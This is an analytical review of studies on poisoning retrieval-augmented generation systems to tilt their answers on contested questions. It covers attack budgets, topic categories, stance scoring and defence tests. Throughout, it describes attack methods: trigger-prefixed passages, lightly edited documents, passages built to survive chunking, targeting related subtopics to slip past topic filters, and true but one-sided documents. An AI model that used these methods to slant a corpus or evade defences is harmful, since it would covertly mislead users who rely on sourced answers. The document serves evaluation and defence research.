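# Measuring opinion manipulation in retrieval-augmented generation: attack budgets, topic categories and tests of defences

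## What a stance-targeted attack on a RAG system is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents related to a question, and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity work this way, as do many in-house assistants in medicine, law and customer service. Updating the documents costs an operator far less than updating the model, and readers can check an answer against its sources. The document collection is the weak point because much of it often comes from Wikipedia, forums, news sites and the open web, where outsiders can write. Someone with no access to the model can therefore still influence its answers by supplying documents.

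A stance-targeted attack uses this route to make a system's answers to a contested question favour one side more often than they otherwise would. The attacker adds or alters a few documents, which this report calls planted documents (most papers use the term "poisoned"). A text's stance is pro if it supports the position named in the question, con if it opposes it, and neutral if it does neither. The target stance is the one the attacker wants the answers to take.

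### From question to answer

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives "Should genetic testing be regulated?" as an example of a question that fact-checking cannot settle. A RAG system that answers it has a corpus, which is all the documents it can draw on; a retriever, which ranks those documents for each question; and a generator, the language model that writes the answer.

The retriever works by turning texts into vectors, long lists of numbers that stand for their meaning. It computes one for every document in advance and one for the question when it arrives, and scores each document by how close the two lie. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, with $f_Q$ and $f_T$ as the programs that encode question and text, the score is

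$$\mathrm{score}(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big)$$

where Sim is usually a dot product or a cosine. The top few documents, often three or five, become the context. The generator receives the question, the context and an instruction to answer from it. Everything else in the corpus, which may run to millions of documents, plays no part in that answer.

Suppose the context holds three documents. Without an attack, they are, in order, a patients' group's argument for regulation, a trade body's argument against it, and an encyclopedia entry. The answer will probably give both sides. An attacker who wants answers against regulation now plants one more document. If it ranks fourth, it doesn't enter the context and has no effect. If it ranks second, it pushes out the encyclopedia entry, leaving two documents against regulation and one in favour. The generator may still write a balanced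 answer, because the patients' group's argument remains in the context and developers train many models towards neutrality on disputed matters.

A planted document therefore works only if the retriever picks it and the generator follows it. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and their experiments separate the two. They planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages to make the system give a particular wrong answer. When the planted texts were copies of the question, they filled the whole context, but the wrong answer appeared for only 3% of questions. Text optimised only to force the wrong answer never reached the context, and that answer appeared for 2% of questions. With text built to meet both conditions, it appeared for 97%.

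False passages with nothing added to help them rank filled 48% of the context places but still produced the wrong answer for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the same kind of passage filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. How hard it is to get a document retrieved depends heavily on the questions and the corpus, so the success rate on one collection is a poor guide to the rate on another.

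Once retrieved, planted texts also compete with the clean documents in the context. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five places the planted texts held, and the attack succeeded more often as the number rose. When most of the documents were clean, the generator could often still answer from them. For a stance attack, the result of this second test is probably a matter of degree. A generator either names the wrong chief executive or doesn't, but its answer on genetic testing can mention both sides and still favour one.

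### Why counting wrong answers does not carry over

All six of the stance studies described below cite *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, eighteen months after first posting it. Its measure is simple. The experimenters took 100 closed questions from each of three datasets, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer for each, such as "Tim Cook". After planting their texts they checked whether the wrong answer appeared as a string in the system's output. With $M$ questions $Q_i$ and chosen wrong answers $R_i$, the attack success rate is

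$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer to }Q_i\text{ contains }R_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. When the experimenters read the answers themselves, across five models, their rates came within eight percentage points of the string match. They chose closed questions deliberately, because such questions have specific answers to match.

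A contested question has no $R_i$. "Yes, with limits" is not an error, and neither is "no". In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the shape of the formula and replace the string match with a stance label, so that for a set of questions $\mathcal{Q}$ and a target stance $S_t$ the attacker tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{stance}(\text{answer to }q)=S_t\big]$$

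Replacing a target answer with a target stance makes an attack harder to evaluate in two ways. The evaluator can no longer use a string match, which needs no judgement, and has to label stances with a classifier that can be wrong. The more serious problem is that the target stance may turn up in a large share of answers before anyone has planted anything, because the corpus or the model already leans that way. An invented wrong answer hardly ever turns up by chance. In Zou and colleagues' failed attacks on the Wikipedia corpus, it appeared for 1 to 3% of questions. The raw count of answers with the target stance therefore means little without a clean run, in which the same system answers the same questions with nothing planted.

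*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different weakness in other standard checks. Fact-checking, comparison with outside knowledge and checks for consistency between documents all assume that the planted text contains an error, but there is none to find if every planted sentence is true. Faithfulness scores, such as those in the RAGAS evaluation toolkit, measure whether an answer agrees with its context, so an answer that accurately restates three documents against regulation will score well. Developers normally want a generator to stick closely to its documents, but the more closely it does so, the more fully it will pass on any slant in them.

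An answer can therefore be accurate, properly sourced and one-sided. It could list the drawbacks of regulating genetic tests, each with a citation, and leave out every reason to regulate them. Yang and colleagues add that one such answer is not a problem in itself, since some questions may deserve a firm reply. They are concerned about a system that leans the same way across a set of contested questions, so researchers measure stance over sets of questions.

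### Six studies, from one question to a network

*Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues), posted in July 2024, is the earliest of the six papers. Its attacks target one question at a time and use passages from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against positions in public controversies. The attacker puts a short generated text, called a trigger, at the front of each passage that already holds the target stance, to raise the passage's rank. Because the attacker writes no arguments, any shift in the answers comes mostly from reordering opinions already in the corpus. *FlippedRAG*, by largely the same group at Wuhan University, tests the same design on 30 randomly chosen topics against more retrievers and generators.

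People usually ask more than one question about a subject, and a document tuned to one question may never be retrieved for the next. Gong and colleagues therefore targeted a topic's whole set of questions and averaged success over the set. Their attack also plants a different kind of document, an existing one with a short trigger added and its wording lightly edited, within limits on how far the text may drift from the original. They presented the work at USENIX Security in August 2025, alongside *PoisonedRAG*.

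In February 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) returned to attacks on single questions in *Confundo* and examined whether earlier results would hold in a working system. Real systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them, and a cut can fall in the middle of a planted passage. Earlier tests often used documents too short to need cutting. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write short passages that still work after such a cut. The attacker then places these passages inside an ordinary-looking document. The model can write passages to produce biased opinions, wrong facts or invented facts in the system's answers. An operator who tests a system with a fragile attack and sees little effect may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

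In June 2026, *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) widened the target again by starting from a root topic and mapping the subjects around it. If the root topic is whether there is an AI bubble in the stock market, an attacker can leave that question alone and plant documents that surface for questions about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment or the dot-com bubble. A reader who asks several questions around the subject then meets a slight lean in many of the answers. The attack uses related subjects because operators already neutralise or filter answers on some sensitive topics, and this protection tends to cover only the topic itself.

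In October 2026, Yang and colleagues presented the plainest of the six attacks, which involves no tampering. Their planted documents are new texts that a language model wrote from supplied sources. They argue one side only, without triggers or false statements. Two human annotators examined 252 of the 588 documents and, after review of the doubtful cases, judged all 252 to be verifiable, supported by their sources and clearly on the intended side. An earlier attack, BadRAG, included a mode that slants answers through selected facts, but it is built around hidden triggers. Yang and colleagues wanted to know how one-sided but true documents affect answers without such triggers, though their main purpose was to test a defence.

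An attack that uses true but one-sided documents is also the hardest to tell apart from ordinary advocacy, because campaign groups and trade associations routinely publish such documents. The number of documents and the purpose behind them make it an attack, and neither is visible in a single text. Yang and colleagues used documents written by a model, and they acknowledge that their results may not hold for material written by human advocates.

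### What the attacker can see and do

| Study | System attacked | Target | Planted document | Attacker's means besides planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, July 2024 | coCondenser retriever; Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-14B generators; 3 documents in context | One question | Existing passage with a trigger in front | Unlimited questions to the system |
| Chen and colleagues, *FlippedRAG*, 2025 | LangChain chat system; four retrievers; Llama-3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Vicuna-13B; 3 documents | One question | Existing passage with a trigger in front | Unlimited questions to the system |
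| Gong and colleagues, *Topic-FlipRAG*, 2025 | LangChain system that rewrites each question in the light of the conversation | A topic's questions | Lightly edited document with a trigger | Questions to the system, whose replies include the source documents |
| Hu and colleagues, February 2026 | Systems that split documents into chunks | One question, however worded | Generated passage inside an ordinary document | Stand-in retrievers and generators, used to train the passage writer; cannot question the system |
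| Gong and colleagues, *DiscourseFlip*, June 2026 | Several combinations of retriever, generator and corpus | A network of related topics | Added or altered document, within length limits | Stand-in models for the retriever and generator |
| Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | BGE-large retriever; Claude Opus 4.8 and four other generators; 5 documents | 42 topics, five questions each | New document, true and one-sided | None needed |

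None of the six attackers can see inside the target's retriever or generator, or change the operator's instructions to the model. Researchers call this a black-box setting. *PoisonedRAG* included both this and a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the retriever's parameters. An outsider might know them if the operator uses a published retriever.

Assumptions about the attacker still vary a good deal within the black-box setting, and the ability to query the system helps the attacker most. Replies can reveal which documents the retriever prefers, and with enough of them an attacker can train a stand-in retriever and test planted text on it privately. This is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found in March 2025 that ChatGPT with web search would reproduce the passages it had retrieved. Outsiders can't query a company's closed assistant, so Hu and colleagues' attacker, who can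 only prepare documents and wait, is the better model for that case.

*FlippedRAG* also assumes that the attacker knows what users will ask. An attacker can plausibly predict that users will ask about a famous controversy, but their exact wording is harder to predict. Hu and colleagues found that slight rephrasing could halve the effect of existing attacks.

All six studies assume that the planted documents get into the corpus. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption with an earlier estimate, which they describe as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The experiments begin after the planting has succeeded, so they don't test the assumption. An operator who vets sources carefully should therefore discount the shifts that these studies report.

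To measure such an attack, an evaluator chooses contested questions, sets a budget for what the attacker may plant, and labels each answer pro, con or neutral, usually with a second language model as judge. A score then compares the labels from runs with and without the attack, and a further run with a defence switched on shows how much of the shift remains. Mistakes in the early steps affect the final result. For example, if the system already takes the attacker's side on half of the questions before the attack, those answers can't shift towards that side, so the attack will look weaker than it is even if every label is correct.

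## Choosing the questions and topic categories

To evaluate a stance attack, researchers need questions on which informed people disagree, and documents that argue each side. ProCon.org supplies both, and presents each topic as a question, such as "Should Corporal Punishment Be Used in K-12 Schools?". Chen and colleagues describe more than 80 topics in fields such as health, education, government and society, with about 30 passages per topic, each labelled pro or con. The 42 topics that Yang and colleagues used are almost evenly balanced, with 738 pro passages and 740 con.

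ProCon is convenient because it sets out to present both sides of each question, but a company's files or the open web may hold far more on one side. A clean run on ProCon material therefore probably gives answers closer to neutral than a clean run on a system in real use would. The site is also in English, and some of its questions concern American institutions, so the results may not apply to disputes elsewhere.

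*FlippedRAG* mixes the ProCon passages into a larger collection of mostly unrelated text, for a total of about 500,000 documents. That total is a poor guide to how hard the attack is, because a planted document competes mainly with the 30 or so passages on its own topic. Passages on unrelated subjects will rarely rank near the top for a question about corporal punishment, for example.

### One question per topic, or many

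Chen and colleagues asked one question about each of their 30 topics. Because they drew the topics at random, the average across them can represent ProCon's topics as a whole, though a single topic changes a success rate by 3.3 percentage points. The design can't show what happens when users word the question differently.

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues wanted a question set closer to the variety of real use, so they had GPT-4o play a user and write 40 sub-questions for each ProCon topic. For "Is Binge-Watching Good for You?" these included "Binge-watching: addictive or relaxing?" and "Opinions on binge-watching trends?". A filter removed near-duplicates, keeping only questions with a similarity score below about 0.85, and the average similarity of the final set was about 0.7. The group's later paper, *DiscourseFlip*, reports that the attack used 23.8 planted documents per 100 questions.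 Since the attacker planted five documents per topic, this implies that about 21 questions per topic remained after filtering.

A set like this can show whether one document influences the answers to many questions on a topic, but not whether the influence extends to questions the attacker didn't foresee, since the attack takes these same questions as input. A stricter test would split the list, build the planted documents with one half and score the answers to the other half.

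Extra questions on a topic also add less information than their number suggests, because answers on one topic tend to lean the same way. If $m$ questions share a topic and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, 21 questions are worth 1.9 and five are worth 1.7. An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of model calls should usually spend them on more topics.

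Yang and colleagues use 210 questions on 42 topics and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole topics. They draw 42 topics at random with replacement, average the stance over all the questions in those topics, and repeat this 5,000 times. The spread of the averages gives a 95% interval. Resampling individual questions instead would probably make the interval too narrow. Because their attack uses no triggers, its results should depend less on a question's exact wording than those of the other attacks.

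### A network of related questions

For *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues needed sets of related questions about a subject. They started with 40 root topics from ProCon and Wikipedia's list of most-revised pages, which tend to cover subjects of lasting attention and disagreement. They used GPT-5-mini to expand each root into a tree of subtopics, kept only the subtopics that matched a Wikipedia entry, and removed redundant branches.

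A model then wrote three questions about each remaining subtopic. The researchers instructed it to write neutral questions of opinion, such as whether something is reasonable, that named the subtopic and had no more than 12 words. They picked one question per subtopic at random, which produced 5,843 questions, an average of 146 per root topic. They built the corpus from a web search for each question.

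The network can measure how far an attack reaches, which the other designs can't. But the result depends on the neighbours that GPT-5-mini proposed, and every question counts equally, however rarely users would ask it. An attack that moves 30% of the questions in a network may therefore move much more or much less than 30% of the answers that users see. The attack also refines its documents against the same questions that are later used to test it. The two unused questions at each subtopic could serve as a separate test.

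### How the wording fixes what "pro" means

An answer is pro or con only in relation to a stated position, and a set of questions written from a topic can easily omit that position. For example, "Binge-watching: addictive or relaxing?" can't be answered yes or no, so a judge has to label the answer against the parent question. "Opinions on binge-watching trends?" states no position.

One of Yang and colleagues' topics is whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote, but one of its questions, "Is there a preference for digital voting methods?", is about what people prefer. "Digital voting" may also include online voting, which some of the planted pro documents criticise to defend voting machines. An answer that closely followed those documents could reasonably receive either label.

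In a network, the problem grows with distance from the root. If the root topic is the AI bubble, an answer that recommends Microsoft's shares is pro Microsoft but con on the bubble. *DiscourseFlip* compares each answer's score with the target stance on the root topic, so the comparison makes sense only if the judge also scores each answer in relation to the root.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by writing one position statement per topic and giving it to the judge with every answer. The evaluator can also word some questions the other way round and reverse their labels. A model that answers yes to both "Should genetic testing be regulated?" and "Should genetic testing be free of regulation?" tends to agree however the question is worded. If all the questions were worded in one direction, the evaluator would mistake that tendency for a pro stance.

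Wording also limits what an average over topics can show. In American politics, a pro answer to "Should abortion be legal?" is usually the liberal one, while a pro answer on corporal punishment in schools is more often conservative. A model with a steady political leaning would answer pro to one and con to the other, and the two would cancel in the average. In Yang and colleagues' clean run, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.043 on a scale from -1 (all con) to +1 (all pro), so its pro and con answers nearly balanced over the whole set. The model may still have leaned one way on particular subjects, and an average over a category of similar subjects could show this.

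### Results by category in Topic-FlipRAG

*Topic-FlipRAG* divides the ProCon topics into four categories: health and environment, government and politics, education, and society and culture. For each category, it reports average stance variation (ASV), the mean size of the change in an answer's stance score on a scale from 0 (con) to 2 (pro). Answers vary somewhat even without an attack, so the paper also reports a clean ASV, which can be subtracted to estimate the attack's effect.

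With Llama 3.1 as generator, Contriever as retriever and con as the target stance, education has an ASV of 0.30 and a clean value of 0.18, a difference of 0.12. The difference for society and culture is 0.37 (0.64 - 0.27), so education looks about three times as resistant. But the contrast is weaker with other retrievers. With DPR, the difference for education is 0.20 (0.41 - 0.21), the same as for health. With ANCE, it is 0.17 for education and 0.16 for health.

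The table gives the same subtraction for every combination. In each cell, the first number is for con as the target and the second is for pro.

| Retriever and generator | Health and environment | Government and politics | Education | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.32 / 0.27 |
| Contriever, Llama 3.1 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.12 / 0.20 | 0.37 / 0.17 |
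| ANCE, Qwen2.5 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.19 |
| ANCE, Llama 3.1 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.32 |
| DPR, Qwen2.5 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.14 |
| DPR, Llama 3.1 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.20 |

Education has the lowest value in five of the 12 comparisons, ties for lowest in a sixth, and never has the highest. Its average is 0.18, against 0.21 for health, 0.24 for government and 0.25 for society. This is some evidence that opinions on ProCon's education topics are harder to manipulate, but it is weaker than 12 independent comparisons would provide, because all 12 use the same topics. A few resistant education questions could lower every figure in the column.

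The effect of target stance also varies with the retriever. Gong and colleagues observe that health questions are harder to push towards pro than towards con. The table supports this for Contriever and DPR, but the order reverses for ANCE with both generators. For society and culture questions with Llama 3.1, con is far easier than pro under Contriever (0.37 against 0.17), but pro is easier under ANCE (0.32 against 0.25).

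Some figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. With con as the target, the text gives Llama 3.1's ASV as 0.55 for society and 0.41 for education, which it describes as relatively resistant, but the table gives 0.64 and 0.30. The figures in the text were probably copied from the wrong cells, since 0.55 is Qwen2.5's value for society and 0.41 is Llama 3.1's value for education with pro as the target. Society has the higher ASV either way, but anyone who quotes the study should use the table.

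### A different order in FlippedRAG

In an appendix to *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues report results for four similar themes. Their main measure is the opinion manipulation success rate (OMSR), the share of answers that moved towards the target stance. The table lists OMSR for Llama-3, Mixtral and Vicuna, in that order. The last column shows the increase in the share of target-stance documents in the top three, first for a pro target and then for a con target.

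| Theme | OMSR, target pro (%) | OMSR, target con (%) | Rise in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 33, 44, 44 | 44, 44, 33 | 0.25 / 0.33 |
| Society | 33, 33, 17 | 33, 50, 50 | 0.38 / 0.27 |
| Government | 62, 54, 62 | 38, 62, 62 | 0.43 / 0.38 |
| Education | 57, 71, 43 | 24, 14, 43 | 0.42 / 0.42 |

Government is the easiest theme to manipulate here, and society has the lowest average, although it had the highest in *Topic-FlipRAG*. Both studies took their topics from ProCon and used similar attacks. If some categories were much easier to manipulate than others, the two rankings should have agreed more closely.

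The most likely reason that they don't is that each theme has few topics. The percentages fit nine topics on health, six on society, 13 on government and seven on education, which add up to 35, although the main experiment had 30 topics. (The 24% for education, printed as 23.57%, fits no whole number out of seven and is probably a misprint for 28.57%.) With only six topics on society, a different result on one of them moves the theme's rate by 17 points. A success rate of 62%, or eight of 13 government topics, has a 95% interval from about 36% to 82%. For two of six society topics, the interval runs from about 10% to 70%.

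Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to the retriever, whose rankings were easier to manipulate for government and education, but their education results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The share of target documents in the top three rose by 0.42 whichever side the attacker took, yet Mixtral moved towards pro on 71% of the topics and towards con on only 14%. Mixtral may have been harder to sway with con arguments about schools, or its answers may already have been mostly con, leaving little room to move further that way. A clean run for each theme would help distinguish these explanations, but the appendix reports none.

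### Percentages that depend on the size of the network

In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues used politics, sports, entertainment and society as categories, with nine to 11 root topics in each. When the target stance was con, the attack moved 47% of the questions in sports, 36% in entertainment, 28% in politics and 26% in society. They suggest that sports was easiest because its corpus was smaller and its topics more tightly focused.

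The attack budget probably contributes as well. The attacker could plant ten documents per root topic in every category, but an average sports network has 104 questions and an average politics network has 197. Each planted document therefore had to cover almost twice as many questions in politics. The attack moved about 49 questions per root topic in sports and 55 in politics, the reverse of their order by percentage. The percentage measures how much of a subject an attacker can tilt, while the number of questions measures what each planted document achieves.

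The choice of category can also affect results reported without one. In *Topic-FlipRAG*'s test of the attack's components, the full attack has an ASV of 0.64 for Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for Qwen2.5, with clean values of 0.27 and 0.23. All four numbers match those for society and culture with con as the target, so the researchers probably ran this test on that category alone. Llama 3.1's corrected shift there is 0.37, compared with an average of 0.26 over all four categories.

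*DiscourseFlip*'s tests of defences show the same thing. In the test of a defence that rewords the user's question, the undefended figures nearly match those for politics. In the test of one that reranks documents, three of the four undefended stance shifts are identical to those for sports. The undefended shift for *DiscourseFlip*'s own attack is 19% in the first test and 43% in the second. Comparing the two defences directly would therefore partly mean comparing politics with sports.

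### What a comparison of categories needs

The published intervals give a rough idea of how many topics are enough. Yang and colleagues' intervals are about ±0.11 for an average over 42 topics. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of topics, so the average for a category of 20 topics would have an interval of about ±0.16, and the difference between two such categories would have an interval of about ±0.23.

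*Topic-FlipRAG* would have about 20 topics per category if its roughly 80 topics were evenly spread. The comparison with Yang and colleagues is only approximate because the two measures differ, though one step is the same size on both scales. For Llama 3.1 with con as the target, the gap between education and society is 0.25 under Contriever, just outside that margin, but 0.08 under ANCE and 0.05 under DPR. The 0.25 gap is also the largest between any two categories in the table, and the largest of many gaps will often be big by chance.

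By the same arithmetic, an evaluator would need about 100 topics in each category to detect a gap of 0.1. ProCon has fewer than 100 topics in total, so its category results are best read as suggestions to check in a larger test. Reports of these results should give the number of topics and an interval for each category.

The categories also need similar numbers of documents on each topic. Seven planted documents make up 26% of the documents on a topic that began with 20 passages, but 12% on one that began with 50. ProCon topics vary in size, and Yang and colleagues report that with seven planted documents per topic, the planted share averaged 18.9%. It would have been 16.6% if every topic had had the average number of passages, about 35. The average is higher because planted documents make up a larger share of small topics. A category with more small topics will therefore look easier to manipulate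 even if its subject makes no difference. To avoid this, an evaluator can cut every topic to the same number of passages before planting, or plant documents in proportion to each topic's size. The supply of neutral documents can also differ. For some questions on two of the 42 topics, over-the-counter birth control and standardised testing, the system could find no neutral documents.

The last requirement is to measure each category's average stance before any documents are planted, because the starting point can change a comparison. In Yang and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.8, the average stance after the heaviest planting was +0.373 with pro documents and -0.325 with con documents, which makes pro planting look slightly more effective. Measured from the clean score of +0.043, however, the stance shifted more towards con (0.368) than towards pro (0.330). This difference is well within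 the uncertainty, but ignoring the starting point would cause a larger error in a category with a stronger initial leaning.

A model's own leaning may also explain an odd result for Gemma-4-31B, another of the tested generators. With con documents planted, its average was only -0.095, while the other three models fell to between -0.314 and -0.424. With pro documents it reached +0.318, much closer to the others. Gemma may lean towards pro answers on these topics, or it may resist con documents in particular. Its figures also rest on fewer answers, because refusals and content filters removed up to 18 of its 210. Because filters react to subject matter, they could remove more answers from some categories than others, so an evaluator should report the number of usable answers in each.

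A clean run measures the combined leaning of the model and the corpus. To separate the two, an evaluator can also ask the model the same questions without any documents. If its answers on education still lean con, the leaning comes from the model. If they lean con only when the system retrieves documents, the corpus is more likely to be the cause, and a different corpus would probably change the category result.

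## Setting the attack budget and counting what reaches the model

The attack budget limits what the attacker may plant in the corpus. Evaluators can compare two stance shifts only if they know each attacker's budget, and the studies state their budgets in different units. Evaluators also have to count how many planted documents reach the generator, because it reads only a handful of documents for each question.

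### Units for a budget

The simplest unit for an attack budget is documents per question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al.) planted five texts per question, and *FlippedRAG* (Chen et al.) planted three to ten. Documents per topic is a better unit when several questions draw on the same planted documents.

The poisoning share compares the planted documents with those already on the topic. If a topic has $N$ documents and the attacker adds $n$, the share is

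$$r=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

If the attacker alters $n$ existing documents instead, the total stays at $N$ and the share is $n/N$. ProCon averages about 30 passages per topic, so altering three to ten gives a share of 10% to 33%. Altering documents only reorders the opinions on a topic, while adding documents also changes their proportions.

An evaluator can also report the planted documents as a share of the whole corpus, or as a share of the document slots in the context. The share of the context is a result of the attack, because it depends on what the retriever returns, while an attacker can fix the other quantities in advance.

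| Study | Planted documents | Added or altered | Questions that share them | Places in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, *PoisonedRAG* | 5 per question | Added | 1 | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues, *FlippedRAG* | 3 to 10 per question | Altered | 1 | 3 |
| Gong and colleagues, *Topic-FlipRAG* | 5 per topic | Altered | About 21 | 3 |
| Gong and colleagues, *DiscourseFlip* | 10 per root topic | Added or altered | 146 on average | 5 |
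| Yang and colleagues | 2, 4, 5 or 7 per topic | Added | 5 | 5 |

Some studies also limit the text of each planted document. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues let edits change at most a fifth of the original text (an edit ratio of 0.2) and require the edited version to stay close to it in meaning. The median ProCon passage in Yang and colleagues' collection is 66 words long, which would allow about 13 words of edits. The attack then adds a trigger of about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which the ratio doesn't include.

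An edit limit that leaves out the trigger tokens does not count the part of the attack that does most to raise a document's rank. The trigger alone increased the share of target-stance documents in the top three by 17 percentage points, compared with 8 for the edits alone and 27 for both together.

*DiscourseFlip* allows each planted document up to 500 tokens meant to influence the generator, and lets the attacker change up to 100 tokens to improve the document's rank. Gong and colleagues cut their corpus into passages of at most 512 tokens, so the 500-token limit lets the attacker write almost an entire passage. The 100-token limit is larger than a typical ProCon passage. These limits keep planted documents to a normal length, but they restrict the attacker far less than an edit ratio of 0.2 does.

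### One attack, three denominators

The relative size of the heaviest attack in Yang and colleagues' experiments depends greatly on the denominator. They planted seven documents on each of 42 topics, 294 in all, and each run used documents on one side only.

The planted documents equalled about 0.6% of the 51,898 documents in the clean corpus, but they made up 18.9% of the ProCon documents on the topics after planting. An average of 1.743 of the five documents in the context (35%) were planted in the runs with pro documents, and 1.424 (28%) in the runs with con documents.

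The corpus share is the least informative of the three because most of the corpus has nothing to do with the questions. Chen and colleagues tested this by enlarging their corpus from 2,000 to 100,000 documents. This cut the share of any fixed number of planted documents 50-fold, yet the attack weakened only slightly, and each further enlargement had less effect. The 0.6% also covers 42 unrelated topics. An attacker who cares about only one needs seven documents, or 0.013% of the corpus.

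The poisoning share better reflects the pool of documents the retriever chooses from, but it depends on which documents count as on-topic. Yang and colleagues counted only ProCon documents. Their corpus also held 420 neutral encyclopedia documents about these topics, an average of ten per topic, which compete for the same places in the retrieved results. For a topic of average size, including them lowers the share from 16.6% to 13.4%.

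A poisoning share of 18.9% gave the pro side only a modest majority of the documents on the topic. The two sides began almost level, and adding 294 pro documents raised the pro side from 50% to 58% of the total.

The context share is higher than the poisoning share because the retriever picked planted documents more often than chance. Five documents picked at random from a topic's ProCon documents would include about 0.94 planted ones on average. The retriever picked 1.5 to 1.8 times as many, although the planted documents contain no triggers. One probable reason is that a model wrote each planted document to argue the topic's main question, while many ProCon passages make a narrower point.

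Yang and colleagues also tried drawing the five context documents at random from the retriever's top 20. In the pro runs, an average of 1.267 of the five were planted, which implies that about five of the seven planted documents usually reached the top 20.

The share of the context that planted documents take up doesn't fully determine how far the answers move, and the stance of the other documents in the context also matters. The pro documents took more places than the con documents, but the con documents shifted the answers slightly more from the clean run. In one of the defence tests, a method that let in fewer planted documents left more skew.

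### Averaging shares over topics

The 18.9% is the average share of planted documents across 42 topics, and small topics pull it above the 16.6% for a topic of average size. For example, if an attacker adds seven documents to a topic of 15 and seven to a topic of 55, they make up 31.8% of the first topic and 11.3% of the second, an average of 21.6%. Seven documents added to a topic of 35, the average size of the two, would make up only 16.7%.

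In general, if $N_t$ is the number of original documents on topic $t$, $\bar N$ is the average over $T$ topics and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n}{N_t+n}\;\approx\;\frac{n}{\bar N+n}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{(\bar N+n)^2}\right)$$

The correction is never negative, and it grows with the variation in topic size. ProCon's 1,478 passages average 35.2 per topic, so two, four, five and seven planted documents would make up 5.4%, 10.2%, 12.4% and 16.6% of a topic of average size. Yang and colleagues report averages of 6.4%, 11.9%, 14.4% and 18.9%. All four gaps are consistent with a standard deviation in topic size of roughly 16 passages.

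Pooling the topics gives the lower figure of 16.6% (294 planted documents out of 1,772). The average of shares suits a stance score in which every topic has the same number of questions, while the pooled share describes the attacker's total effort. Comparing one study's average with another's pooled share creates a false difference of two or three percentage points.

### How the shift grows with the budget

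Yang and colleagues ran their attack at four budgets in both directions, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator and no defence. The table gives the stance score, from -1 (all con) to +1 (all pro), with its 95% interval.

| Planted per topic | Poisoning share | Score with pro documents | Score with con documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 [+0.014, +0.215] | -0.129 [-0.234, -0.019] |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 [+0.124, +0.335] | -0.197 [-0.301, -0.086] |
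| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 [+0.187, +0.409] | -0.234 [-0.343, -0.119] |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 [+0.260, +0.483] | -0.325 [-0.429, -0.215] |

The score moves further from zero at every step in both directions. Neighbouring intervals overlap a great deal, so no single step is convincing alone, but the consistent order is. If the number of planted documents made no difference, four scores would fall in this order by chance about once in 24 tries, and both sets would do so about once in 576.

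The interval for two pro documents includes the clean score of +0.043, so it gives little evidence that the attack had any effect. The evidence is stronger for two con documents, where the interval excludes the clean score. Yang and colleagues see evidence of a shift even at the smallest budget because all eight intervals exclude zero, but the clean score was not zero to begin with.

The clean score is also uncertain because Yang and colleagues reused answers from an earlier experiment and have no record of the exact model version that generated them. An error in this score would make the attack look stronger than it is in one direction and weaker than it is in the other.

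The distance between the pro and con scores avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the clean run. It is 0.244 with two planted documents, 0.427 with four, 0.531 with five and 0.698 with seven. Dividing by the number of planted documents gives 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10, so the effect is nearly proportional to the budget over this range, with a slight decline per document. Yang and colleagues tested nothing below two documents or above seven, so the table doesn't show whether a single document has an effect or where the growth stops.

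Two other studies varied the budget further, and both found diminishing returns. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues planted between one and ten documents, and the attack kept getting stronger, but more slowly after the third. The model's context in their setup holds three retrieved documents, so three planted ones can fill it, and further ones help mainly when some of the first three are not retrieved.

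In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues planted five to 20 documents per root topic. ASV, here the mean movement of answers towards the target stance, was 13.8% with five documents, 25.4% with 15 and 28.6% with 20. These figures are consistent with the paper's results for political questions with "con" as the target stance, where the standard budget of ten documents gave 19.0%.

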